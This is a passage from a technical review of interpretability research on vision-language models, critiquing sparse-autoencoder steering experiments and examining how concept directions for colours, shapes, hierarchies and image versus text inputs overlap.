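The sign of an intervention makes a large difference even with a single set of features. Doubling the Pattern features and removing them move the activation by the same distance in opposite directions, but doubling changed about 10% of the answers while removal changed 57%. Weakening features might therefore do more damage than strengthening them, whatever the angle between the two sets.

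The lengths of the vectors suggest that the union intervention mainly affects the Global features. Zhou describes the two interventions as equally large. Since one adds *P* and the other subtracts half of *U*, *U* must be twice as long as *P*, which agrees with the ratio that Zhou reports. If we set the length of *P* to 1, then

‖*U*‖² = 1 + ‖*G*‖² − 0.66‖*G*‖ = 4

This gives *G* a length of 2.09. The cosine between *U* and *G* is (2.09 − 0.33)/2 = 0.88, while that between *U* and *P* is only (1 − 0.33 × 2.09)/2 = 0.15. These figures are approximate because lengths and angles vary between tokens, but they imply that the union intervention was nearly the same as weakening only the Global features.

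None of the paper's tables includes the obvious comparison, the Global set by itself at 0.5. If that intervention alone lowers accuracy on the synthetic questions by two points, there is no interference to explain. Zhou argues that the size of the union vector cannot be the cause, because accuracy did not recover to "additive levels" after the vector was shortened to the length of the Pattern vector. But we cannot know the additive level without knowing the effect of the Global set alone.

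### How informative are the controls?

Zhou repeated the interventions on the synthetic questions with randomly chosen features in place of the selected ones. The ranges are standard deviations over five random seeds.

| Intervention | Questions | Change in accuracy | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern at 2.0 | 600 | +1.03 ± 0.7 | 11.0% |
| Random features at 2.0 | 600 | −0.77 ± 1.0 | 15.4% |
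| Union at 0.5 | 600 | −1.67 ± 0.6 | 14.7% |
| Union at 0.5 | 1,000 | −0.62 ± 0.8 | 15.2% |
| Random features at 0.5 | 600 | −0.67 ± 0.5 | 14.7% |

Random features changed as many answers as the union did. With 600 questions, the union lowered the score by one point more than the random features did, but with 1,000 questions it lowered the score no more than they did. Zhou treats the −0.67 as a null result and the −0.62 as part of a "collapse signature". The union's effect also does not converge as the sample grows. It was −0.10 with 200 questions, −1.55 with 400 and −1.38 with 800.

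The Pattern set had higher accuracy and fewer changed answers than its control, which suggests that the model tolerates a stronger Pattern signal better than an arbitrary change. This finding is better supported than the other synthetic one, but it concerns only one set and doesn't show how two sets combine. Random features would be a more useful control for the union on NLVR2, because the union's loss was much larger there.

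In another control, Zhou added random vectors of the same length as the union vector. These also lowered accuracy, but unlike the union vector, they did not make the model describe absent objects. This difference would be meaningful if it were measured, but the accuracy tests asked only for the letter of an option, and Zhou leaves standard measurements of invented objects to future work.

### Was the printed formula the one used?

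Zhou also ran a range of scales at layer 10. At a scale of 1.0, the formula multiplies every feature by 1 and leaves the activation as it was, so the answers should not change at all. These are some of the results:

| Scale | Change in accuracy | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −25.5 | 48.1% |
| 0.5 | −16.6 | 34.5% |
| 1.0 | −16.0 | 33.1% |
| 1.5 | −17.8 | 38.2% |
| 2.0 | −4.7 | 27.2% |

At 1.0, the model lost 16 points and changed a third of its answers. Zhou interprets the pattern as a threshold, below which the model amplifies a weak steering signal as noise and above which a strong signal overrides it. But under the formula, 1.0 means no steering signal at all.

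Adding *s* times a fixed vector would not explain the numbers either. The damage should then disappear as *s* approaches 0, but 0.2 was the worst scale tested.

The code may have replaced the activation with the SAE's approximation of it, after rescaling the chosen features. The approximation is imperfect, so this would do damage even at a scale of 1.0. The loss was nearly constant between 0.45 and 1.5, as we would expect if most of it came from a fixed error. The error could be especially large at layer 10 because Zhou reused the SAE from layer 21. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which provides SAEs for the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 model families, trained a separate one for each layer. This would not explain the partial recovery at 2.0.

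The random features point to a similar problem at layer 21. Only 32 of the 32,768 features are active at a time, so a randomly chosen feature is active about once in 1,000 cases. Zhou puts the Pattern set at roughly 0.03% of the dictionary, or about ten features. Ten random features would all be inactive about 99% of the time, so multiplying their activations by 2.0 or 0.5 would usually change nothing. Yet the random sets changed about 15% of the answers. This would be explained by an SAE approximation error, or by a step that rescaled every steering vector to a standard length, however small it was originally.

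In discussing limitations, Zhou also says that the intervention holds the vectors at a constant magnitude throughout the answer, but under the printed formula their magnitude would vary with the features' activations. Until someone checks the code, it is unclear whether the calculation of the union vector above, which uses the printed formula, also applies to the experiment. If Zhou added the vectors directly, for example, both interventions would have strengthened their features.

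### What do the two sets represent?

Pattern and Global are types of question, not visual concepts such as red or round. Zhou selected features that were more active on one type than on the others. These features could be responding to the wording of the question or, for Pattern, to the panel of tiles. One Pattern feature that Zhou illustrates was active on the tiles but not on the background. The probes could also be relying on wording, since a phrase like "how many" is often enough to identify the type. A probe trained on the words alone would show how much of the 99.4% depends on the image.

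Each question also belongs to exactly one type, and centring alone would give seven equally distinct types an average cosine of −0.17 with each other. A negative cosine between Pattern and Global is therefore less surprising than one between red and round, which can describe the same object.

The value of −0.33 also doesn't describe a typical pair of features. Zhou found that 45% of the pairs with one feature from each set had a negative cosine. Unrelated directions would give about 50%, so this isn't evidence of widespread antagonism, as Zhou took it to be. The −0.33 must come from a minority of pairs with large negative cosines or strongly active features, or from many small overlaps that add up, as in the earlier example of averaged sets. With ten equally strong, mutually orthogonal features in each set, an average cosine of −0.033 between pairs would be enough to produce it.

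The sign of the cosine between the features' contributions depends on how Zhou calculated the average changes. If both changes came from scales above 1, or both from scales below 1, the contributions have the same cosine as the changes. If one came from a scale of 2.0 and the other from 0.5, the sign reverses and the cosine is +0.33.

The SAE may also represent the model's own features poorly. Zhou trained it on averaged activations from the 6,000 synthetic training images. If each image supplied one average, the dictionary had more than five times as many directions as training examples, and many directions could therefore reflect individual images.

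The linear representation hypothesis does not require orthogonal subspaces, as the example of red and round showed. Zhou presents the result as a limit of the hypothesis on the mistaken grounds that the standard theory does require them.

### A later paper blames positive overlap instead

Two months later, *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (Zhou, 2026) gave a different account of why combinations of features fail, without citing the March paper. It used Qwen-VL-Chat, an earlier Alibaba VLM, and about 500 SAE directions for colours, shapes, materials and sizes in CLEVR images.

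The new theory concerns the effect of a combined steering vector on features that nobody intended to activate. Let *u* and *v* be two steering vectors and *d* the direction of an unrelated feature, chosen at random in *n* dimensions. The expected square of the unwanted reading is

(‖*u*‖² + ‖*v*‖² + 2*u* · *v*) / *n*

This value increases with the overlap between *u* and *v*. For two vectors of length 1, it is 1.34/*n* at a cosine of −0.33, 2/*n* if they are orthogonal, and 2.66/*n* at +0.33. By this account, the anti-alignment in Qwen3-VL should have made the union safer.

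Zhou then argues that the unwanted readings build up because the ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero. Without it, positive and negative errors would tend to cancel, but with it only the positive ones remain. Features in the same category, such as two colours, typically overlapped by about 0.15, far more than random directions do, and Zhou links this overlap to earlier failure.

The evidence for the new mechanism is also limited. The overlap of 0.15 is an absolute value, so it does not show that the cosines were positive. The published version of the formula replaces 1/*n* in the last term with roughly 1/√*n*, which exaggerates the effect of overlap 64-fold for *n* = 4,096. The main outcome is calculated by passing the steering vector through the SAE's decoder and encoder, so it measures how much the SAE confuses its features, not whether the VLM gives worse answers.

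No independent replication of either paper seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

### Features can interact at any angle

A simpler reason why two interventions may not add up is that later layers process activations nonlinearly. In research on language models, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) prove in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* that if the rest of the model responds linearly to an activation, the effects of separate features on the output add exactly, whatever the angles between the features. Any departure from this sum must therefore come from nonlinearity in later layers. For example, adding *P* and *G* to *h* changes a linear output *w* · *h* by *w* · *P* + *w* · *G*, whether the cosine between *P* and *G* is −0.33 or 0.

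Such departures can be large. Ma and colleagues added combinations of 16 published steering vectors to the language model Llama-3.1-8B and measured the effect on a benchmark of exam questions. A statistical model that summed the vectors' individual effects left about 64% of the variation between combinations unexplained. Including interactions between pairs of vectors reduced this to 39%.

Interactions also occur without anti-alignment. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) suppressed three features related to the philosophy of mind in a language model. The cosines between the features were −0.02, 0.11 and 0.24. When the researchers suppressed one feature, the model still wrote meaningful text and used the other two. When they suppressed all three, it produced grammatical sentences without real content. Zhou's union result could be similar, in that the model may still work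 after losing part of one set but not after losing part of both.

### Experiments that would decide the matter

Several fairly simple experiments could establish whether anti-alignment causes the union to fail:

- Run every combination of Pattern and Global at scales of 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0. These nine runs would include Global alone and both sets strengthened together. The run with both scales at 1.0 has to reproduce the unsteered answers exactly, which would also test the code.
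- Compare interventions of equal size. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) does this for a vision model by setting the size of each intervention relative to the length of the original image activations. In Qwen3-VL, the interventions should also have the same sign.
- Change only the angle. We can split *G* into a part along *P* and a part orthogonal to it, then reverse the part along *P*. The cosine changes from −0.33 to +0.33, while the length and 89% of the squared length's content stay the same. If anti-alignment is the cause, the harm should mostly disappear. The altered *G* would also have to be tested alone, since the reversal could change its own effect.
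- Switch individual features on and off. Ma and colleagues removed random subsets of 16 active features, kept the rest of the activation fixed and estimated the interaction of each pair. With the Pattern and Global features, one could then check whether pairs with more negative cosines interact more harmfully. As a baseline, they repeated the test with rotated directions that span the same subspace.
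- Use better random controls. The random features should be active as often and as strongly as the selected ones, and the comparison should include NLVR2, where the union did the most damage.
- Train new SAEs on varied images, with a separate one for each layer, and repeat the selection of features. If the cosine changes substantially from one SAE to the next, −0.33 is a property of a particular dictionary and not of Qwen3-VL.

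## How do the directions of colours, shapes and other visual concepts overlap, and why?

The cosine of −0.33 in Qwen3-VL was between features for types of question, not for concepts such as "red" and "round". Savietto, Campbell and colleagues studied colours and shapes directly in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026). They extracted concept vectors from three open VLMs, found that the vectors overlap in a regular pattern, and linked this overlap to the models' mistakes in crowded pictures.

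### Swapping one colour for another

The three models were Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters), InternVL2.5 (8 billion) and Gemma 3 (12 billion). Savietto and colleagues took the activations at the point where the image tokens enter the language model, and compared three ways of extracting a vector:

- **Centroid:** average the tokens that show the concept, subtract a global average and scale the result to length 1.
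- **Probe:** train a linear probe to detect whether an image contains the concept. The probe uses a single vector both to decide which tokens to attend to and to read the concept from them.
- **PCA probe:** train a probe for every concept in a set, find the main axes along which the resulting vectors differ (principal component analysis), and discard everything outside those axes.

They tested the vectors by swapping one concept for another in every image token:

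*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*_A)*v*_A + (*h* · *v*_A)*v*_B

The swap removes the activation's component along concept A and adds the same amount along concept B. For example, if red is (1, 0) and blue is (0, 1), the activation (3, 1) becomes (0, 4). Unlike additive steering, the swap has no strength setting to tune.

Savietto and colleagues ran the colour test on 60 photographs of objects in six colours. They swapped each colour for each of the other five and counted a success when the model named the new colour. After one swap, Qwen2.5-VL described a red rose as blue. A harder test used synthetic images and 36 coloured shapes, such as "red square". Swapping object A for object B counted as a success only if the model reported B, no longer reported A, and still reported a third object, C. The table gives the success rates.

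| Test | Model | Probe | PCA probe | Centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours in photographs | Qwen2.5-VL | 3.7% | 32.2% | 84.7% |
| | InternVL2.5 | 61.1% | 92.0% | 88.4% |
| | Gemma 3 | 3.7% | 16.3% | 95.7% |
| Coloured shapes | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.0% | 44.2% | 78.1% |
| | InternVL2.5 | 2.0% | 46.8% | 35.9% |
| | Gemma 3 | 0.0% | 17.9% | 75.3% |

The centroids came from synthetic images with a single shade of each colour, so their success in photographs is good evidence that these models have a fairly general direction for each colour.

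The plain probes did badly even though they detected colours in new synthetic images with at least 99.6% accuracy. Savietto and colleagues suggest that the probes learned shortcuts, directions that separate the training classes but that the model doesn't use in its processing. A simpler possible explanation is that a probe's weights are a readout direction, which can differ from the displacement that changes a concept. The swap also moves an amount equal to *h* · *v*_A, so it hardly changes activations that extend only a little way along the probe's vector. Some failures could therefore come from an intervention that was too small.

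Another result shows that a probe's accuracy is a poor predictor of how useful it is for steering. When Savietto and colleagues trained probes on the plain average of all tokens, accuracy on coloured shapes in Qwen2.5-VL fell from 99.9% to 88.3%, but steering success rose from 0% to 53.5%.

Shapes were harder to change in photographs. Edits using the centroids succeeded in 19.7% of cases in Qwen2.5-VL, 1.1% in InternVL2.5 and 25.8% in Gemma 3. Success depended heavily on the original shape. In Qwen2.5-VL, swaps away from a star worked 86% of the time, but swaps away from a square worked only 1% of the time. Savietto and colleagues point out that a drawn square is itself an object, whereas the squareness of a road sign is a property of the sign. A vector from isolated drawings may not capture shape as a property of another object.

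Based on the success with coloured shapes, they suggested that the models combine colour and shape by addition. The test does not establish this, because each of the 36 vectors came from its own images. A direct test would have added a separate "red" vector to a separate "square" vector. Objects A, B and C also never shared a colour or shape, so the test does not show whether changing a red square also affects a red circle.

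### How similar are a red square and a red circle?

The cosines between the 36 vectors fit an additive structure. Pairs that shared a colour or a shape were more similar than pairs that shared neither, in all three models and with every extraction method.

We can work out what exact additivity would predict. Suppose that colour and shape are fully independent, contribute equally to each vector, and have six equally distinct values each. Before centring, two coloured shapes have a cosine of 0.5 if they share one feature and 0 if they share none. Centring gives any two different colours a cosine of −1/(6 − 1) = −0.2, and does the same for shapes. The cosine between two coloured shapes is the average of their colour cosine and their shape cosine:

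- **One feature in common:** (1 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4
- **No feature in common:** (−0.2 − 0.2)/2 = −0.2

The published cosines for Qwen2.5-VL are higher than the additive prediction. In an experiment described below, Savietto and colleagues plotted the model's accuracy against the cosine between a target object and the most similar other object in the image. The plotted cosines range from about 0.4 to 0.8. Yet in about a fifth of the images, no other object shared the target's colour or shape, and the additive prediction for those images is a cosine of −0.2.

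Unequal contributions cannot explain the low end of this range. If colour made up 80% of each vector's squared length, two red objects would have a cosine of 0.76 and two squares 0.04, but objects that share neither colour nor shape would still have a cosine of −0.2. But real colours are not equally distinct. Red is closer to orange than to blue, and the plot always uses the most similar object.

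The choice of mean could also matter. Savietto and colleagues subtracted a "global activation mean". If that average covers every token, white background dominates it, and subtracting it leaves behind whatever all coloured shapes have in common. Suppose this common part makes up a share *s* of each vector's squared length. A cosine of *c* then becomes

*s* + (1 − *s*)*c*

With *s* = 0.5, the predicted values rise from −0.2 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.7, close to the range in the plot. Subtracting the mean of the 36 centroids instead would show how much of the overlap comes from this common part.

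Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-VL with four colours and four letter shapes (*Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, 2026). They compared the model's table of similarities with two idealised tables. In the compositional table, objects that share a feature are partly similar. In the conjunctive table, each combination has its own unrelated code, so a red T is no more similar to a red L than to a green L. The model's table correlated at 0.93 with the compositional table and 0.63 with the conjunctive one.

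A purely compositional code would also give a value of 0.63, so this value is not evidence for a partly conjunctive code. If the compositional table contains 1 for identical objects, 0.5 for objects that share one feature and 0 for objects that share none, its correlation with the conjunctive table is 0.63, because both tables have 1s in the same places.

### Hues lie on a warped circle

Savietto and colleagues also extracted centroids for 100 hues evenly spaced around the colour wheel. The centroids form a closed loop but are unevenly spaced along it. For example, hues that people call green lie close together.

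They take this as a sign that the categories of language distort the model's representation of colour. That is possible, but the vectors come from a point before the language model, so language could have caused this only through training. The colour wheel they used, HSV, also matches human perception poorly. People see little difference between many of its neighbouring greens, so part of the warping could reflect how colours look rather than what we call them.

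The similarity between two hues falls steadily as they move apart, up to about 90°. It reaches a minimum somewhat further on and then rises again, so opposite hues are not the least similar ones. On a flat circle, the cosine would keep falling to −1 at 180°. The rise is possible because the loop bends through more than two dimensions. As an illustration, let the vector for hue θ be

(cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ)

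For two hues separated by an angle Δ, the cosine similarity is then (cos Δ + cos 2Δ)/2. It is −0.5 at 90°, reaches its minimum of −0.56 at about 104°, and returns to 0 at 180°.

Savietto and colleagues describe the pattern as interference between distant colours. Some of the negative cosines may just come from centring the vectors. If they subtracted the average of the hues and the centred vectors are about equally long, the average cosine between different hues must be about −0.01. Neighbouring hues have large positive cosines, so some other pairs must then have negative ones.

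The pattern of similarities between hues was nearly the same in the three models, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.98. Savietto and colleagues regard this pattern as a universal constraint, but the models may have learned similar things from similar data, since all three were trained on large collections of images and text.

### Does overlap cause mistakes?

VLMs often make binding errors, in which they attach a feature to the wrong object. For example, a model may report a red circle in a picture that contains only a red square and a green circle. Overlap could explain this error, since the vectors for a red square and a green circle are both similar to the vector for a red circle.

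Savietto and colleagues tested this with 4,752 synthetic images of coloured shapes. They asked each model whether a particular target, such as a purple heart, was present among 2 to 40 other objects, called distractors. They grouped the images into bins by the cosine between the target and its most similar distractor, then correlated this similarity with accuracy across the bins:

| Model | Target present | Target absent |
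|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | −0.90 | −0.83 |
| InternVL2.5 | −0.90 | −0.88 |
| Gemma 3 | −0.97 | −0.69 |

With more similar distractors, the models missed targets and reported ones that were not there. In Qwen2.5-VL, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to roughly 70%.

These correlations show that average accuracy falls as similarity rises. They do not measure how well similarity predicts whether a single answer is right, because averaging within a bin removes most of the variation between images. Suppose that accuracy in five equally large bins is 100%, 92.5%, 85%, 77.5% and 70%. The correlation is −1 across bins but only −0.30 across individual answers, each scored right or wrong, so similarity accounts for about 9% of the variation between answers.

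Savietto and colleagues varied how many distractors had the target's colour or shape. These distractors also have the highest cosines, so a simple count of shared features might predict the mistakes equally well. Comparing images in which no distractor shares a feature with the target but the cosines differ would better separate the two effects. For a red circle, the distractor could be an orange pentagon in one image and a blue star in the other.

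A second experiment avoids both problems. The models saw 4 to 12 coloured squares and had to choose the one most similar to a query colour. To estimate confidence, Savietto and colleagues measured how far the score of the chosen answer exceeded the average score of the others. They then calculated how much more similar the chosen colour was to the query than the alternatives were. Across individual trials, this difference in similarity had a correlation with confidence of 0.78 to 0.84 when they measured similarity by the cosine between concept vectors, but only 0.60 to 0.66 when they used distance on the colour wheel.

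The vectors therefore contain information about the models' confidence that the HSV colour wheel lacks. They were only slightly better than the wheel at predicting which square a model would choose, with 70 to 75% correct compared with 67 to 72%. A measure of colour difference based on human perception would be a stronger baseline.

Neither experiment changed the overlap itself, so neither shows that it causes the mistakes. Haputhanthri and colleagues provide evidence for one step between the overlap and the mistakes. When Qwen2.5-VL searched for an object, its attention went mostly to distractors that shared a feature with the target, and much less to the rest.

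They then trained one copy of the model to "point", writing down the position, shape and colour of each object in turn before answering, and another copy to answer directly. Both copies learned to find a single target almost perfectly among 50 objects. When the test images contained unfamiliar combinations and more than one target, only the pointing model remained accurate, although additional targets should make the task easier. It also attended much less to distractors.

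Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that handling objects one at a time prevents binding errors while the model keeps its compositional representations. If so, the same overlap can be harmful or harmless depending on how the model uses it. But their training changed all of the model's weights, so it could have changed the overlap too. Measuring the cosines again after training would show whether it did.

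### Shared parts and graded properties

The additive form of the LRH implies some overlap. If the vector for a red square is the sum of a red vector and a square vector, it must overlap with the vector for a red circle, which also includes the red vector. Orthogonal vectors for all 36 coloured shapes would be evidence against additivity.

Properties that vary by degrees also cause overlap. Two circles of slightly different sizes look almost the same, so a model whose activations change smoothly will give them similar vectors. In the simplest case, size has a single direction *v*, and the vectors for circles of different sizes are different multiples of *v*. After centring, the vectors for two large circles have a cosine of 1, and those for a large and a small circle have a cosine of −1, as the LRH predicts.

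Hues are a more complicated case because they form a loop, so no single direction can represent every hue. The overlap between the directions for red and orange is still compatible with the linear representation hypothesis.

### Values that exclude each other

A traffic light normally shows only one of red, amber or green at a time. If the vectors for three such values are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and after subtracting their mean, the cosine between each pair is −0.5.

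Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extend their earlier theory to concepts with several mutually exclusive values. They represent such a concept as a simplex, which is a triangle for three values and a tetrahedron for four. According to their 2024 poster on the theory, the proof assumes that for any split of probability among the values, some activation produces it. The simplex's sides can differ in length, so the theorem does not fix the angles.

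Small networks may learn opposite directions for such values. Elhage and colleagues found that when two features rarely occurred together, their networks tended to give them negatively overlapping directions. This overlap causes little error because a red light produces a negative reading for green, which the network can treat as zero.

Such overlap conflicts neither with the LRH nor with the expectation of right angles, which covers only concepts that can vary independently.

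### Categories within categories

Every picture of a dog is also a picture of an animal, so "dog" and "animal" cannot vary independently. Park and colleagues start from the requirement that steering a concept from "dog" to "cat" should not change the probability that the object is an animal. This leads to the rule mentioned earlier, that "animal" is orthogonal to the difference between "mammal" and "animal".

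The rule requires some concept vectors to overlap. Let "animal" be (1, 0, 0), "dog" (1, 1, 0) and "cat" (1, 0, 1). The difference between dog and animal is (0, 1, 0), which is orthogonal to the animal vector. But the cosine between dog and animal is 0.71, and between dog and cat it is 0.5. Changing a dog into a cat adds (0, −1, 1) and leaves the animal component unchanged. A positive cosine between two kinds of animal is thus part of the theory.

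Park and colleagues tested their predictions on more than 900 concepts in the language models Gemma and LLaMA-3. According to their 2025 conference slides, the cosines in Gemma followed the concepts' distances in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meanings. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the method uses only the model's output word vectors and works only for single-token concepts. The results therefore do not establish how a VLM arranges pictures of animals.

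Repeating the test with image centroids also requires a good baseline. If the animal centroid is the average of the centroids for dogs, cats and all the other kinds, the differences between those centroids and their average sum to zero. The average dot product of these differences with the animal centroid is then exactly 0, whatever the model has learned. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* raises a similar objection, showing that nonsense categories produced the same right angles.

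Nava and Wyart explain the hierarchy by how often words occur together. In their theory, apart from differences in level in the hierarchy, word vectors vary most along the axis that separates the broadest branches, such as animals and plants. Later axes separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They fitted the theory to a small tree of organisms and found that similarity falls to about 29% of its previous value with each step through the tree. This gives "bird" and "animal" a cosine similarity of 0.29, and "bird" and "fish" 0.08. Pictures could produce a similar hierarchy, since related animals often look alike and appear in similar places, but this remains to be tested.

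### Concepts that occur together

Skis usually appear with snow, although either can appear without the other. If a model represents the two concepts with overlapping directions, the linear representation hypothesis can still hold, but the overlap contradicts the expectation that separable concepts are orthogonal.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show why such an overlap can be useful. They trained small networks to compress a list of features and then rebuild it. For feature *i*, the network adds up

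‖*wᵢ*‖²*fᵢ* + (sum of *wᵢ* · *wⱼ* × *fⱼ* over the other features) + a constant

where *fᵢ* is the feature's value and *wᵢ* its direction, and then replaces a negative result with zero. The middle term is interference. Suppose that the vectors for skis and snow each have a squared length of 0.7 and a dot product of 0.3, which is a cosine of 0.43. When both are present, the reading for skis is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, so the interference supplies what the shorter vector lacks. When there is snow without skis, the reading for skis is 0.3 instead of 0. A negative constant can suppress this false reading at some cost in accuracy.

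Shorter vectors are an advantage because training often includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Prieto and colleagues trained networks on the 10,000 most common words in a collection of Wikipedia articles. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay restored them. Months formed a circle, with "Christmas" near "December".

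In their own small networks, however, Elhage and colleagues had found that features that occurred together had orthogonal directions when there were enough dimensions, and similar directions only when there were not. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. A few broad patterns account for much of the variation in real text, which makes sharing directions worthwhile, while the earlier artificial data had no such patterns.

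Co-occurrence can also create an apparent overlap that is not in the model at all. Suppose that a model has orthogonal directions of equal length for skis and snow, and that snow appears in 90% of the pictures with skis and 10% of those without. The difference of means for skis is then

skis + (0.9 − 0.1) × snow

This vector has a cosine of 0.62 with the true snow direction. Savietto and colleagues avoided the problem by using every combination of colour and shape equally often. Researchers using ordinary photographs have to balance the images first, or the result may reflect the photographs rather than the model.

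### Too many concepts for the available dimensions

When a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable, so overlap of this kind follows from the LRH.

In one experiment, Prieto and colleagues used 12 features whose correlations formed a cycle, like those of the months. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With 6 to 10, it put them in opposite pairs, and with 12 it gave each feature its own orthogonal direction. The same features can therefore have positive, negative or zero cosines depending on how many dimensions the network has.

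However, a lack of dimensions is a poor explanation for the overlap between coloured shapes. Qwen2.5-VL has 3,584 dimensions where Savietto and colleagues measured it, enough for all 36 vectors to be exactly orthogonal. The earlier estimate for random directions gives room for about 7,800 directions with all pairwise cosines within ±0.1. The usable space may be smaller, because activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, but 36 is still very few by comparison.

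The more likely reason is that the model reuses the same colour and shape directions in every combination. A separate code for each combination would be feasible with 36 combinations but not in general, since ten properties with six values each give about 60 million combinations.

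## Do images and text use the same concept directions?

The direction from "two" to "three" differs between pictures of dots and pictures of fingers. Text differs from both kinds of picture far more than they differ from each other, so a model might represent "red" in one direction when the input is the word and in another when it is an image of the colour. If the directions are the same, researchers can extract a vector from text and use it to change how the model processes images. This is useful because contrasting sentences are much easier to produce than contrasting photographs.

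### The modality gap

*Mind the Gap* (2022) showed that CLIP puts images and text in two completely separate regions of its shared space, even though training pulls each image towards its caption. This separation is the modality gap. According to *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt* (2024), it is approximately a constant offset:

image vector − caption vector = *g* + noise

Here *g* is the same for every matching pair and is orthogonal to the directions along which content varies.

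A constant offset distorts the cosines between images and text but leaves concept directions alone. Suppose that *g* has length 1, all vectors have length 1 and there is no noise. An image of a dog is then *c* + *g*/2 and its caption is *c* − *g*/2, where *c* is the shared content, with a squared length of ¾. The image of the dog has these cosines:

- **With its own caption:** ¾ − ¼ = 0.5
- **With an unrelated image:** 0 + ¼ = 0.25
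- **With an unrelated caption:** 0 − ¼ = −0.25

The dog picture and its caption have a cosine similarity of only 0.5 despite having identical content, and a cat picture could easily be more similar to the dog picture than the caption is. Retrieval still works because the offset lowers the picture's cosine with every caption equally. Like the mean that centring subtracts, the offset cancels when one embedding is subtracted from another in the same modality, so the direction from cat to dog is the same in images and text. A model can therefore have a large modality gap and still use one set of concept directions.

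In real models, the gap between image and text vectors is not quite constant. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) shifted the vectors so that their means matched and found that image and text vectors were still clearly distinguishable.

Researchers also disagree about what causes the gap. *Mind the Gap* traces it to the untrained networks, whose outputs already occupy separate narrow cones, and argues that training preserves the separation. But *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) reports that a gap emerges even when training starts without one. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) concludes that nobody yet has a mechanistic explanation.

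### One concept, two directions

In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs on image vectors and text vectors from CLIP-type models. For each of 65 kinds of object, they picked the image feature and the text feature that best identified it. The average cosine similarity between the two features' directions was 0.49.

The directions are therefore related but far from identical. Some of the difference could come from the SAEs, since two SAEs rarely learn exactly the same directions even from similar data. However, directions matched better between two image SAEs, or two text SAEs, than between an image SAE and a text SAE, so modality also contributes. Co-occurrence in the data may be another cause. For example, the image direction for "elephant" could include grass and sky that captions leave out.

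Lee, Kwon and colleagues also argue that the modality gap implies that images and text use different concept directions. This follows only because their theoretical model builds each vector from concept directions with no constant term. With a constant term, the gap could exist even if every concept had the same direction in both modalities. The measured cosine of 0.49 is better evidence that the directions differ.

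### Features that respond to only one modality

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on images and text together, using 600,000 vectors each from CLIP, SigLIP, its successor SigLIP2, and another image-text model, AIMv2. They gave each feature a modality score:

average activation on images / (average activation on images + average activation on text)

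A feature that responds only to images scores 1, and one that responds only to text scores 0. In all four models, most features scored close to 0 or 1, and these features accounted for almost all of the total activation.

Papadimitriou and colleagues tested whether features that respond to only images or only text point along the modality direction, which separates the two. For each feature, they tried to classify inputs as images or text using only the dot product with the feature's direction. Many of the strongest features were nearly perfect classifiers, but a substantial number of features did little better than guessing, especially in CLIP and AIMv2. These features responded to only one modality even though their directions were almost orthogonal to the modality direction.

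Both can be true because an SAE feature is active only when its reading is high enough. Suppose a feature's direction has a cosine of 0.1 with the modality direction, and images and text lie one unit from the midpoint on opposite sides. Modality then adds 0.1 to the reading for an image and subtracts 0.1 for a text. Suppose also that content contributes −2, −1.5, −1 and so on up to 2, with each value equally common in images and text. The highest reading is then 2.1 for an image and 1.9 for a text. If the feature needs a reading of at least 2 to be active, only images can activate it, so its modality score is exactly 1. But no cut-off on the same readings can correctly tell images from text more than 56% of the time.

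The SAEs that Papadimitriou and colleagues used keep only the features with the highest readings active, so a feature must outrank other features instead of passing a threshold.

A feature that responds to only one modality may thus reflect the design of the SAE as much as the model. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) supports this with an SAE that selects features one at a time and subtracts each before choosing the next. Given a photograph of a zebra and a sentence about one, this SAE may first select modality-specific features and then a shared "zebra" feature, probably because subtracting the first few features removes most of the offset.

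Dhimoïla and colleagues instead rewarded their SAE slightly for using the same features on an image and its caption. Most features then responded to both modalities, while a few very strong ones responded to only one and behaved like a constant offset. Removing the single-modality features nearly closed the gap. They report that this did not harm performance, and their results support this for five of the six models they tested. In the sixth, the smaller version of CLIP, their measure of lost retrieval accuracy was 0.125, compared with at most 0.021 in the others.

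Lee, Kwon and colleagues object that forcing two different directions into one feature loses information. If a concept's image and text directions have a cosine of ρ, the best single direction lies halfway between them and misses (1 − ρ)/2 of the concept's squared length. At ρ = 0.49, that is about a quarter. When they trained two SAEs separately and matched their features afterwards, the active features alone identified the right caption for an image 16.0% of the time, compared with 4.7% for an SAE trained with the reward. The two papers test different things, because Dhimoïla and colleagues rebuilt the full vectors before testing retrieval, while Lee, Kwon and colleagues compared the lists of active features. With a cosine near 0.5, an SAE can reasonably represent a concept with either one feature or two, so we cannot determine how the model represents it by counting shared features.

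### Steering with a vector from the other modality

In an October 2026 study, Zeng and colleagues tested whether a vector from one modality can steer the other. They used UniAR (8 billion parameters), Emu3.5 (34 billion) and Liquid (7 billion), which all generate both text and images. For each of eight concepts, they computed a text vector as the average difference over 100 pairs of sentences, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and an image vector as the average difference over 100 pairs of edited images.

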